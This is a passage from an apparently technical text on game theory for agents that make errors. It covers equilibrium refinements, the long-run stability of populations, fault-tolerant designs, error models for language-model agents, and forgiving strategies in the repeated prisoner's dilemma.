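In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, agents ignore their own future slips. The definition uses a set of intended policies and a sequence of error-prone policies that approaches that set. At every decision point, an agent's intended action must be optimal if the other agents follow the error-prone policies and the agent itself follows its intended policy from then on. The agent must still plan for situations it can reach only through its own past mistakes.

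Mertens preferred quasi-perfection because it ensures that agents reason correctly at every step and never use weakly dominated strategies. Selten's definition cannot always ensure both. In Mertens's voting game, Selten's definition relies on the two agents agreeing about which of them is less reliable, although the game's description does not specify this. Quasi-perfection needs no such agreement, because each agent expects to decide correctly and votes for itself.

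The agents could use measured error rates to identify which of them is less reliable, and ignoring those rates can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose one agent decides wrongly 2% of the time and the other 1%. If each votes for itself, a coin toss determines which one decides, and the decision is wrong 1.5% of the time on average. If the less reliable agent votes for the other, the error rate falls to 1%.

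Hillas and Kohlberg report van Damme's theorem that a proper equilibrium of a game written as a table of complete plans is quasi-perfect in every step-by-step game that reduces to that table. An analyst who doesn't know the order in which an agent makes its internal choices can therefore check for properness once. This check is stricter than necessary, since some equilibria are quasi-perfect in every such step-by-step game but not proper.

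### Errors that recur in a population

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob (1993) and Peyton Young (1993) studied which outcomes a population spends its time in over the long run when agents keep adapting to one another and errors never stop. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it doesn't vanish as the error rate goes to zero.

Suppose 20 agents each play the two-agent joint project with every other agent in every round. Each agent chooses the action that would have done best against the others' last actions, but takes the opposite action 1% of the time. Joining is the best reply if at least 15 of the other 19 agents joined. If everyone is joining, five simultaneous errors are enough to make the whole population work alone within two rounds, whereas switching everyone from working alone to joining takes 16 simultaneous errors.

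Five or more agents err together about once in 730,000 rounds, and 16 or more about once in 2 × 10^28 rounds. The agents therefore work alone nearly all the time, although joint success yields more. An agent that joins gains 1 if its partner also joins but loses 3 if its partner doesn't, so joining is worthwhile only when partners are very reliable.

The predicted long-run outcome can take too long to reach to be relevant. With 100 agents and a 1% error rate, the 25 simultaneous errors needed to end universal joining occur about once in 10^27 rounds, so a population that starts by joining would in practice continue to do so. This calculation also assumes that agents err independently. If all the agents instead err together in 1% of rounds, each shared error switches the whole population between joining and working alone, and the population spends about half its time in each state.

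With two agents, the result depends on the type of error. Suppose the agents revise their actions one at a time and err at the same rate in every situation. A single error can disrupt either outcome, so the agents both join as often as they both work alone. If errors instead follow the logit formula with λ = 4.6, an agent leaves a successful joint project with odds of about 1 in 100, since leaving lowers its payoff by 1. It joins a partner that is working alone with odds of about one in a million, since joining lowers its payoff by 3. The pair then spends about 9,900 times as long with both working alone as with both joining.

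Garrido-Merchán calculates the exact shares for a stag hunt in which an abandoned partner gets 1 instead of 0. At a precision of 2, the agents spend 85% of their time at the safe outcome and 12% at the better one. At a precision of 10, they spend 99.995% at the safe outcome. More training data or a larger network would not help them reach the better outcome more often, because they already estimate their payoffs correctly.

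### A limited number of arbitrary errors

Kfir Eliaz (2002) used no error probabilities in studying how to design rules that produce a desired outcome even if some agents are faulty. In this approach, called fault-tolerant implementation, the designer assumes a maximum number of faulty agents but doesn't know which agents are faulty or what they will do. Every non-faulty agent's policy must be a best response no matter which other agents are faulty or how they behave.

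Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern (2006) separated two requirements for this kind of robustness, which Halpern explains in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008). A set of policies is *k*-resilient if no group of up to *k* agents can gain by deviating together, and *t*-immune if deviations by up to *t* agents never make any of the others worse off. A (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium meets both conditions. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust because no agent can gain by deviating alone, but it does not protect agents from each other's errors.

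Halpern illustrates the difference with a group of agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No group of any size gains by leaving, so staying is *k*-resilient for every *k*. But it isn't even 1-immune, because one departure reduces everyone else's payoff from 2 to 0.

Immunity does not depend on how likely an error is. If each of two agents leaves by mistake 1% of the time, an agent that stays has an expected payoff of 1.98, yet the arrangement fails the test of 1-immunity. At the same error rate, staying is a best response in groups of up to 69 agents but not in larger ones, while the test gives the same result for 2 agents as for 70.

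Error rates can help designers choose *t*. Among 100 agents that err independently in 1% of their actions, more than five err at once in about 0.05% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, there is therefore a 41% chance that the number of simultaneous errors exceeds the limit of a 5-immune system at least once. Raising *t* to 7 reduces that chance to about 0.8%. If the agents instead share a fault that makes all 100 err together in 1% of rounds, no value of *t* below 100 protects the system in those rounds.

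Strict immunity is often too demanding, because almost any error slightly lowers some agent's payoff. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) uses (*t*, *r*)-immunity, under which *t* deviating agents can lower another agent's payoff by at most *r*. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) defines a similar version that permits a small loss. An operator could set *r* to the largest loss the system can tolerate.

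Halpern notes that robust equilibria beyond the ordinary Nash case don't exist in every game. They sometimes exist when agents can use a mediator, a trusted third party that collects information and tells each agent what to do. With more than 3*k* + 3*t* agents, the agents can replace the mediator by exchanging messages, even if they don't know one another's payoffs. Guarding against any one agent's self-interest (*k* = 1) and five agents' faults (*t* = 5) therefore takes at least 19 agents. With cryptography and a trusted system of public keys, seven agents can approximately replace the mediator.

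This approach is useful because the analyst doesn't have to know which wrong actions will occur. However, like protection against attackers, it may lower average performance, because "arbitrary" behaviour includes damaging combinations of actions that ordinary errors would almost never produce.

### Error rates that vary between situations

Long-run predictions usually assume the same error rate in every situation. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that these predictions can change if the error rate varies between situations. In their example, many agents repeatedly play the following game with one another, where each number is the row agent's payoff.

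| | Other plays *A* | Other plays *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays *A* | 8 | 0 |
| Agent plays *B* | 4 | 6 |

*B* is the best reply when more than 40% of the population plays it. If everyone plays *A*, about 40% of the agents must err at the same time to move the population to *B*, while moving it back takes about 60%. With equal error rates, the population therefore spends almost all its time playing *B* and earning 6 rather than 8.

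Now let the error rate be ε where *B* is the best reply and ε^*a* where *A* is. The probability of leaving *A* is then roughly ε^(0.4*aN*) for *N* agents, compared with ε^(0.6*N*) for leaving *B*. When *a* exceeds 3/2, leaving *A* is rarer than leaving *B*, and the prediction reverses. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that recurring errors alone don't determine which outcome is selected. For any long-run outcome that is possible without errors, there are small error rates, varying between situations, that make the population spend its time arbitrarily close to that outcome.

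Bergin and Lipman's result needs some error rates to vanish faster than others, which arguably allows too much freedom in how the rates vary. They acknowledge that if the rates differ only by constant factors, the selected outcome stays the same as the rates go to zero. At fixed error rates, however, a constant-factor difference can still change the outcome. If agents err 1% of the time around *B*, the reversal in a large population requires an error rate below about 0.1% around *A*, a factor of ten. Such a difference could easily arise if one situation is simpler or more familiar than the other.

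A better reply is to derive the error rates from an account of why errors happen, but plausible accounts lead to different predictions. Bergin and Lipman suggest that agents earning 8 have little reason to experiment, which makes departures from *A* rarer and favours *A*. Under the logit formula, mistakes are rarer when they lose the agent more. An agent loses 4 by leaving *A* when everyone plays it and 6 by leaving *B* when everyone plays that, so errors are rarer around *B*, which strengthens the original prediction.

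### Error distributions that fit any behaviour

Haile and colleagues raised a similar objection to quantal response equilibrium, which often fitted human behaviour in experiments much better than Nash equilibrium did. They proved that without strong limits on the error distribution, a good fit in a single game is uninformative. For any pattern of behaviour in which every action has positive probability, some distribution of payoff disturbances can reproduce it. This remains true if the disturbances average zero and are independent across actions, as long as different actions can have different distributions. It also holds if the distributions are identical but the disturbances can be correlated.

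To illustrate their construction, suppose an agent chooses the worse of two actions 90% of the time, although it pays 1 less than the other. The disturbance to the worse action's payoff is +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, and the other payoff is undisturbed. The worse action then looks better 90% of the time, so the model fits perfectly. With different disturbances, it would have fitted 10% or 50% equally well.

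Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey (2005) answered with "regular" quantal response equilibrium, which restricts behaviour directly. It requires that every action has positive probability, that probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises, and that better actions are more likely than worse ones. The last condition rules out the example above. *Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* uses a version of matching pennies to show that these conditions restrict behaviour strongly even when no particular formula is assumed. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2016) gives a game with three actions per agent in which the ranking condition alone forces each agent to play every action one third of the time.

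In other games the conditions allow a wide range of behaviour. *M Equilibrium* (2018) gives an example where the logit formula cannot produce one region of behaviour that other regular error distributions can, even when each agent has its own precision. Choosing the logit formula for convenience may therefore exclude outcomes that equally reasonable assumptions would allow.

Rather than rejecting quantal response equilibrium, Haile and colleagues recommend testing it across several games while limiting how much the error distribution can change from one game to the next. They cite work by Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin Kuan Chong in which a single error distribution poorly predicted how people behaved in experiments with different games. Similarly, a precision estimated for software agents on one task may not hold on another.

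### Measuring the errors that matter

If the prediction depends on the error distribution, the analyst must measure that distribution or vary it over its plausible range, rather than assume it. The analyst can first calculate how different the errors would need to be to change the prediction. In Bergin and Lipman's game, with 1% errors around the worse outcome, a tenfold difference in error rates is enough to change it. In a large population playing the joint project, joining would prevail only if errors were about 10,000 times rarer among agents that join than among agents that work alone. The prediction that agents will work alone is therefore much less sensitive to assumptions about error rates, provided the agents' errors are independent.

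Analysts can then focus on measuring the quantity that decides the outcome. For the two agents that share a machine, this is the proportion of slips from waiting that are resets, and the critical value is one third. If 20 of 100 observed slips are resets, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13% to 29%, which supports the prediction that both agents should run jobs. Observing 100 slips takes about 10,000 actions at an error rate of 1%, but about a million at an error rate of 0.01%. When errors are too rare to observe enough of them, the analyst should report the outcomes above and below the critical value.

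## The errors that software agents make and how to model them

The calculations so far assumed error rates. To replace these assumptions with facts about real agents, an analyst needs an error model, which specifies how often errors occur, which wrong action results, and how errors depend on the situation, on time and on one another. The simplest error model is a single rate, and adding any of these kinds of dependence can change the results considerably.

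Little of the available evidence concerns action errors in the strict sense. Most studies of language models count wrong answers, failed tasks or irregular play, and don't record which action the model had selected. Their counts therefore mix action errors with misunderstandings and other failures, and are more useful for studying how failures cluster than for estimating how often agents make action errors.

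### How often errors occur

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, estimated error rates from the agents' moves alone. Five commercial language models each played ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, making 200,000 decisions in all. The researchers compared each agent's ten moves with four simple rules: always cooperate; always defect; tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move; and win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates in the first round and after any round in which both agents made the same choice. The error rate was the share of the ten moves that broke the best-fitting rule. The table shows the average rates over all games and at the smallest and largest of ten payoff scales.

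| Model | Departures per round, all games | Smallest payoffs | Largest payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.212 | 0.202 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.207 | 0.170 | 0.202 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.108 | 0.048 | 0.136 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.114 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.073 | 0.092 | 0.037 |

A departure from the nearest rule need not be an error. The agents knew that the game would last ten rounds, so an agent might cooperate for nine rounds and deliberately defect in the last, when its partner can no longer retaliate. That agent breaks the nearest rule once and has a rate of 0.1, although it made no error. Han and colleagues warn against over-reading the figures, because endgame reasoning and sensitivity to the prompt also move play away from the rules. The count can also miss real errors. Suppose a partner cooperates until it defects in round nine, and a tit-for-tat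 agent then cooperates by mistake in round ten. All ten of the agent's moves match "always cooperate", so the count is zero.

The same experiment did have a real source of action errors. The models replied in free text, and a program extracted the choice from each reply. If the program failed three times in a row, it recorded a defection, whatever the model had chosen. The researchers accepted these automatic defections in up to 2% of decisions. They kept detailed records for only one of the five models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and for that model the program extracted a choice from all 40,000 replies on the first attempt. If the replies were independent, the true error rate from this source was very probably below 0.01% per decision, compared with a departure rate of about 11% for the model.

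Much of the remaining variation comes from random sampling, which counts as part of the policy under the default convention. Lore and Heydari (2026) take the same view in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*. They run their models at a temperature of 0.8, a moderately random setting, to observe the whole distribution of actions rather than only the most probable one.

Researchers who introduce errors themselves can calculate the error rate, but they can easily misstate it. A common method is to replace the agent's selected action, with probability *p*, with one drawn at random from all *m* valid actions. The draw sometimes picks the action the agent selected, so the error rate is *p*(*m* − 1)/*m*, not *p*. A replacement probability of 10% gives an error rate of 5% with two actions, 8% with five and 9.5% with twenty. To get a 1% error rate in a game with two actions,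 the experimenter has to replace 2% of actions.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used a mixture of this kind to disturb teams of agents that had learned by trial and error. A disturbing policy had a weight of 0.1 when it affected every agent and 0.2 when it affected only one. If that policy is uniformly random, a weight of 0.1 means an error rate below 10% in the traffic-control tasks, where agents choose from a list and the random draw sometimes matches the selected action. In tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a robot hand, the draw almost never matches, so the error rate is 10%, though some errors will be slight.

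### Which wrong action results

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of wrong action: random actions, the most damaging action available at that moment, and actions from a policy trained to do as much damage as possible. The last two resemble attacks more than accidents. In 82,620 experiments, which also covered disturbed observations and changed environments, they found that robustness to one type of disturbance did not reliably carry over to another. Teams that coped with noise in every agent's actions could fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. A good result with uniformly random errors is therefore weak evidence about a system whose errors follow a different pattern.

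Language models' mistakes are very unevenly distributed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was especially attractive. These are wrong decisions rather than slips, but an error model for tool calls should probably also put most of the probability on a few plausible alternatives, such as a similar order number or a function with a similar name.

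Other wrong actions never occur, although Selten's trembles give every action a positive probability. A program that accepts only correctly formed commands rejects most garbled ones. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, an unreadable reply could turn cooperation into defection but never the reverse.

Impossible errors matter most in off-path situations. In the contract negotiation, the seller's empty threat to cancel failed because the buyer sometimes reopened the contract by mistake. Suppose that reopening requires a confirmation code, which the buyer's agent can request but no garbled message would contain. With this safeguard, the buyer can still reopen the contract deliberately but never by accident, so the seller loses nothing by planning to cancel, and the equilibrium with the threat survives.

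### Dependence on the situation

Bergin and Lipman showed that error rates which vary between situations can reverse a prediction. For language models, rates may vary even between situations that are identical in game theory. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change anyone's incentives, yet Qwen3's departure rate was about four times as high at the largest payoffs as at the smallest, while Grok's fell by more than half. Some of this reflects a change in policy rather than in errors, since Grok's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91% across the payoff scales. Within every model, the effect of the payoff scale was also about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others, although the Arabic and Chinese prompts differed in content too, because they listed penalties and then asked the agent to maximise a reward.

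An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another. In the joint project, where an abandoned agent gets nothing, raising the error rate from 1% to 4% would reduce the largest group in which joining is a best response from 29 agents to 8. A seemingly harmless change to the instructions could cause such a rise if it altered real errors as much as the payoff scale altered Qwen3's departures.

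Lore and Heydari found that, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, cooperation fluctuated much more in some contexts than in others. They described the same prisoner's dilemma in different ways, such as a business matter or a team project, averaged cooperation in each round over about 200 agents, and measured how far these averages strayed from a smooth trend. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the typical deviation was 0.04 in the team version and 0.41 in the business version.

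Independent random errors cannot explain why the figure is ten times larger in business settings. When 200 agents choose independently, chance moves their average by about 0.035 at most, or 0.05 if the two agents in each game always act alike. A deviation of 0.41 means that many agents changed their behaviour in the same rounds. An error model with independent noise would miss this pattern, whatever its error rate.

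### Errors in runs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* how many steps an agent can take before its chance of having made no errors falls to *s*. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the answer is ln *s* / ln *p*. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693.

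Their experiment shows why the assumption that errors are independent fails. The models received a dictionary that gave each word a number, and in every turn they looked up one word and added its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy per turn still declined over time. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after an error-free history but less accurate after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

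Later experiments support the main finding. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes similar changes to the earlier parts of models' long answers. Corrupting correct statements did more harm than correcting wrong ones did good, and accuracy fell as answers got longer, even when the share of correct statements stayed the same. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, inserted blocks of extra text into a repetitive task. The blocks disrupted a counter that the model had to carry from step to step far more than the work within each step. Agents that must remember a running state may therefore be especially prone to errors that persist.

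An agent can also repeat an action it has just seen fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models that call tools. Once the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, every model became more likely to write the same call again. On 19% of items, the model's most probable output reproduced the failed call token for token, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, and the content of the error message made little difference.

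Records of ordinary use also suggest that one error makes another more likely, but they are harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a programming agent, running on the older model GPT-4. Its edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have made the agent's later edits worse, or the failed edits may have come from harder files. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because the researchers chose which histories contained errors.

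Two states are enough to model errors that occur in runs. Suppose an agent errs with probability *a* = 0.5% after a correct step and *b* = 50.5% after an error. The long-run error rate is then *a* / (1 + *a* − *b*) = 0.005 / 0.5, or 1%. Each run of errors lasts 1 / (1 − *b*) = 1 / 0.495 steps on average, or about two.

The average error rate of 1% does not distinguish this agent from one whose errors are independent, but the two behave quite differently. The agent whose errors come in runs completes 100 steps without an error about 60% of the time, compared with 37% for the other. The chance that it gets both of two consecutive steps wrong is about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the agent with independent errors. A partner that overlooks one mistake but reacts to two in succession would therefore react about 50 times as often to the agent with runs.

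Better recovery shortens runs of errors and lowers the average error rate. If the chance of an error after an error fell to 20%, the long-run error rate would drop to about 0.6%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* adds a third state for irreversible failure, and in that model the agent's long-run survival depends mainly on how quickly it detects an error and recovers.

### Failure rates over long tasks

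In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a human would need for the task. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human 39 minutes, but would reach 99% only on tasks of under two minutes.

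The data came from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded half the time. If the failure rate were constant, the factor would be about three. The larger observed factor suggests that agents fail less often per minute as a task goes on, a view Ord adopted in 2026.

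Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot establish whether the failure rate falls within a task, because differences between tasks can also make the average rate fall. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of 1 per hour on half of its tasks and 0.1 per hour on the other half. The average failure rate starts at 0.55 per hour. After three hours, most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so the average has fallen to about 0.16 per hour, although the rate has not changed within any task.

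Repeated runs of the same task are a better test of whether the failure rate is constant. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds. If the rate falls during a task, the chance that both runs succeed is lower, because they go through the risky early part twice. If the rate rises, the chance is higher.

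Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results indicated a rising rate for the five leading models. In the newer release, they indicated a rising rate for nine of the ten leading models, but for none once Zhao separated tasks with measured human times from tasks with estimated times. A rising rate could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty increases faster than task length. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. There is currently no good reason for an error model to assume that errors decline over time.

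### Errors that several agents share

Software agents are often copies of one model, and copies that receive the same input and always choose the most probable output will make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five agents errs in 1% of its steps, and the system fails if three or more err together. If a tenth of each agent's errors are shared by all five and the rest are independent, the shared errors alone make the system fail in 0.1% of steps.

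| How the errors arise | Three or more of the five agents err together |
|---|---|
| All errors are independent | about once in 100,000 steps |
| A tenth of each agent's errors are shared by all five | about once in 1,000 steps |
| All errors are shared | once in 100 steps |

Even a small shared part therefore determines how often the system fails. Halving the independent errors would hardly change the middle row.

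Random sampling makes copies of an agent differ only in the mistakes that the model makes some of the time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error is of this kind in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They sampled at least 30 responses to each question and divided the error into bias (the model's consistent tendency towards a wrong answer) and variance (the inconsistency between its responses). The share due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even among responses to the same question. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest questions. Copies of an agent are therefore more likely to share their mistakes on short, easy tasks than on long ones.

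Accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of consistency that averages (2*q* − 1)² over tasks, where *q* is the agent's success rate on repeated attempts at a task. An agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks and always completes the rest scores 1, while an agent that fails every task 10% of the time scores 0.64, although both are 90% accurate. The consistent agent's failures are easier to predict, but adding more copies of it doesn't help because they all fail the same tasks. The researchers also measured overall reliability, which includes consistency, robustness to faults and the ability to predict failure. Across 15 models released over two years, it improved much less than accuracy.

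In METR's data, whether a run succeeds seems to depend a lot on the task itself. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which either every run succeeded or every run failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also checked whether the outcomes of runs launched together matched more often than those of runs launched at different times, as they might if the runs shared a technical fault. Zhao found no clear difference, but the check would usually have missed a correlation of 0.1, as large as the shared part in the middle row of the table.

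Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If an operator combines the best available models from different companies, their errors may therefore be less independent than the operator expects.

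Kim and colleagues measured which answer two models give when both are wrong. An error model also needs to specify how often they are wrong together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives an indication. On a test of more than 12,000 questions, 37 models all missed the same 160. Independent errors would have produced only about three such questions, even if each model had got 80% of the test wrong. Some of the 160 may be mistakes in the answer key, but most of them probably reflect difficulties the models share.

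Shared errors also weaken majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Fifteen voters whose errors were independent, each right only 75% of the time, would have reached a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

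### Identifying the intended action

The most direct way to measure action errors is to log each selected action in a fixed format before any other software handles it, and then compare the log with the action that took effect. This catches garbled commands and misread replies. Han and colleagues kept no such log for four of their five models, only the final decisions, so nobody can now tell which defections the models selected and which the program recorded by default.

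A log of an agent's plans cannot reveal a slip that the model makes while writing the plan. If an agent means to refund order 4417 but writes 4471 in both its plan and its tool call, the two match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Logging can also cause errors. If the plans stay in the text that the model reads at later steps, a mistake in one may lead to further mistakes, as in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Storing the log where the model doesn't read it is safer.

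Repeated sampling can identify errors even without a written plan. The analyst restores the situation just before the suspect action and samples the model's next action many times. If the model picks order 4417 in 29 of 30 attempts, the refund of 4471 was an unusual draw, which counts as an error if the analyst treats the most probable action as the intended one. The replay must exclude the suspect action, since a model may repeat a mistake that appears in its input. Small hardware differences can also change a model's output, so even an exact replay may not reproduce the original choice.

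This method cannot detect a systematic mistake, because the model repeats it in every sample. It also misclassifies agents that randomise for good reason, as in matching pennies. Thirty samples can show what an agent usually does but are too few to measure how often it does something else. An action with a probability of 1% will be missing from all 30 about 74% of the time.

Some systems go further and execute whichever action is most common among several samples. If a model choosing between two actions picks the wrong one 10% of the time, a majority vote over five independent samples lowers the error rate to 0.9%. But if it picks the wrong one 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to 68%. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased the number of steps a model could complete. Voting also requires a way to decide when two actions are the same, which is difficult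 for commands that differ in wording but have the same effect.

If the votes come from other models, the majority shows what those models would have done. That can be a useful check before an irreversible action, but it isn't evidence of what the agent selected. A deliberate but unusual choice would be mistaken for a slip, and a slip would go unnoticed if most of the other models would have made the same mistake.

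## Mistakes and forgiveness in repeated games

An analyst can replay a suspicious action or check it against a log, but the agent's partner usually sees only the action and must decide whether to retaliate without knowing if it was an error. Game theorists have studied this decision mostly in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each round, both agents receive 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0.

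An agent gets a higher payoff in any single round by defecting, so cooperation lasts only if defecting lowers the agent's later payoffs. A strategy therefore has to punish defections, but if agents make errors, it will eventually punish a partner that meant to cooperate. The grim strategy cooperates until either agent defects and then defects forever, so it can't recover from an error. If two grim agents each err in 1% of their actions, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. After that, each gets a payoff of about 1 per round.

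### Tit-for-tat with errors

Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, looks more forgiving, but a single mistake can make two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting. If agent A defects by mistake, agent B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation, and in the round after that they swap. Each then receives 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5, until another error occurs, which can lead to mutual defection. In a ten-round example from *Include noise*, part of the manual for the game simulation library Axelrod-Python, one agent's mistake in round 4 starts the alternation and the other's mistake in round 8 turns it into mutual defection.

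The long-run average follows from tracing how each move is copied. A's first move determines what B selects in round 2, which determines what A selects in round 3, and so on. B's first move starts a second chain of the same kind. If each action goes wrong independently with probability ε, the move in round *n* of a chain is cooperation whenever the number of errors so far is even, which has probability

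(1 + (1 − 2ε)^*n*) / 2.

For any error rate above 0 and below 1, the probability that an agent cooperates approaches one half. The two chains of moves are independent, so the agents eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each agent's average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, compared with 3 without errors.

Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low error rates. A lower rate only delays the decline. The probability of cooperation falls to 75% after 34 rounds at an error rate of 1%, and after about 3,500 rounds at 0.01%. Agents that interact only briefly therefore lose little. At a 1% error rate, two tit-for-tat agents receive an average payoff per round of 2.94 over their first 10 rounds, 2.62 over 100 and 2.29 over 1,000.

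Some loss is unavoidable even if nobody retaliates. Suppose two agents always mean to cooperate and each errs in 10% of its actions. Both cooperate in 81% of rounds, each defects alone in 9%, and both defect in 1%, so each averages 0.81 × 3 + 0.09 × 5 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.89 per round. This is the most that both can average at that error rate. It is a useful benchmark for experiments such as the one in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which used the same payoffs and error rate with strategies written by language models. Of the 0.75 that two tit-for-tat agents lose per round, the errors alone account for 0.11 and retaliation for the other 0.64.

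Retaliating also lowers the agent's own payoff here. At a 10% error rate, an agent playing against a tit-for-tat partner has an average payoff of 2.25 if it also plays tit-for-tat and 2.64 if it always intends to cooperate.

### Three ways back to cooperation

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability, here one third. After A's mistake, B forgives A a third of the time. If B retaliates, A has the same chance of forgiving B, and so on. On average, one mistake leads to two retaliations.

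Contrite tit-for-tat assigns each agent a good or bad standing. An agent is in good standing after it cooperates. If it defects, it keeps its good standing only if it was provoked, meaning that it was in good standing and its partner was not. Contrite agents cooperate unless provoked. If A defects by mistake, B therefore defects once but stays in good standing, so A does not retaliate.

An agent using win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates after a round in which both agents made the same move and defects after any other round. If two agents using this strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round. They have then made the same move, so both return to cooperation.

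The table shows the effect of one mistake by A in round 2 when both agents use the same strategy. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and A's move is listed first.

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C, C | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Generous tit-for-tat, if B retaliates and A forgives | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
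| Contrite tit-for-tat | C, C | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C, C | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

The mistake lowers the pair's total payoff by 1, from 6 to 5. Contrition then loses the pair another 1 in round 3, and generosity loses them another 2 on average. Win-stay, lose-shift loses them another 4 because it leads to mutual defection, the worst outcome for the pair. The long-run average payoffs per agent reflect these differences, provided the agents err independently and see every executed action correctly.

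| Strategy of both agents | Average at 1% errors | Average at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 2.74 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 |

These figures change when the agents' errors have a common cause. If two tit-for-tat agents always slip at the same time, one shared slip leads to mutual defection until the next one restores cooperation, so their average payoff is only 2. Contrite agents and agents that play win-stay, lose-shift return to cooperation in the round after a shared slip.

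### The best level of generosity

More forgiveness raises the payoff of two generous agents, but too much makes defection profitable. Write *T* for the payoff from defecting alone (5), *R* for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1) and *S* for cooperating alone (0). Molander in 1985, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in 1992, arrived at this level for the probability *g* of forgiving a defection:

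*g* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

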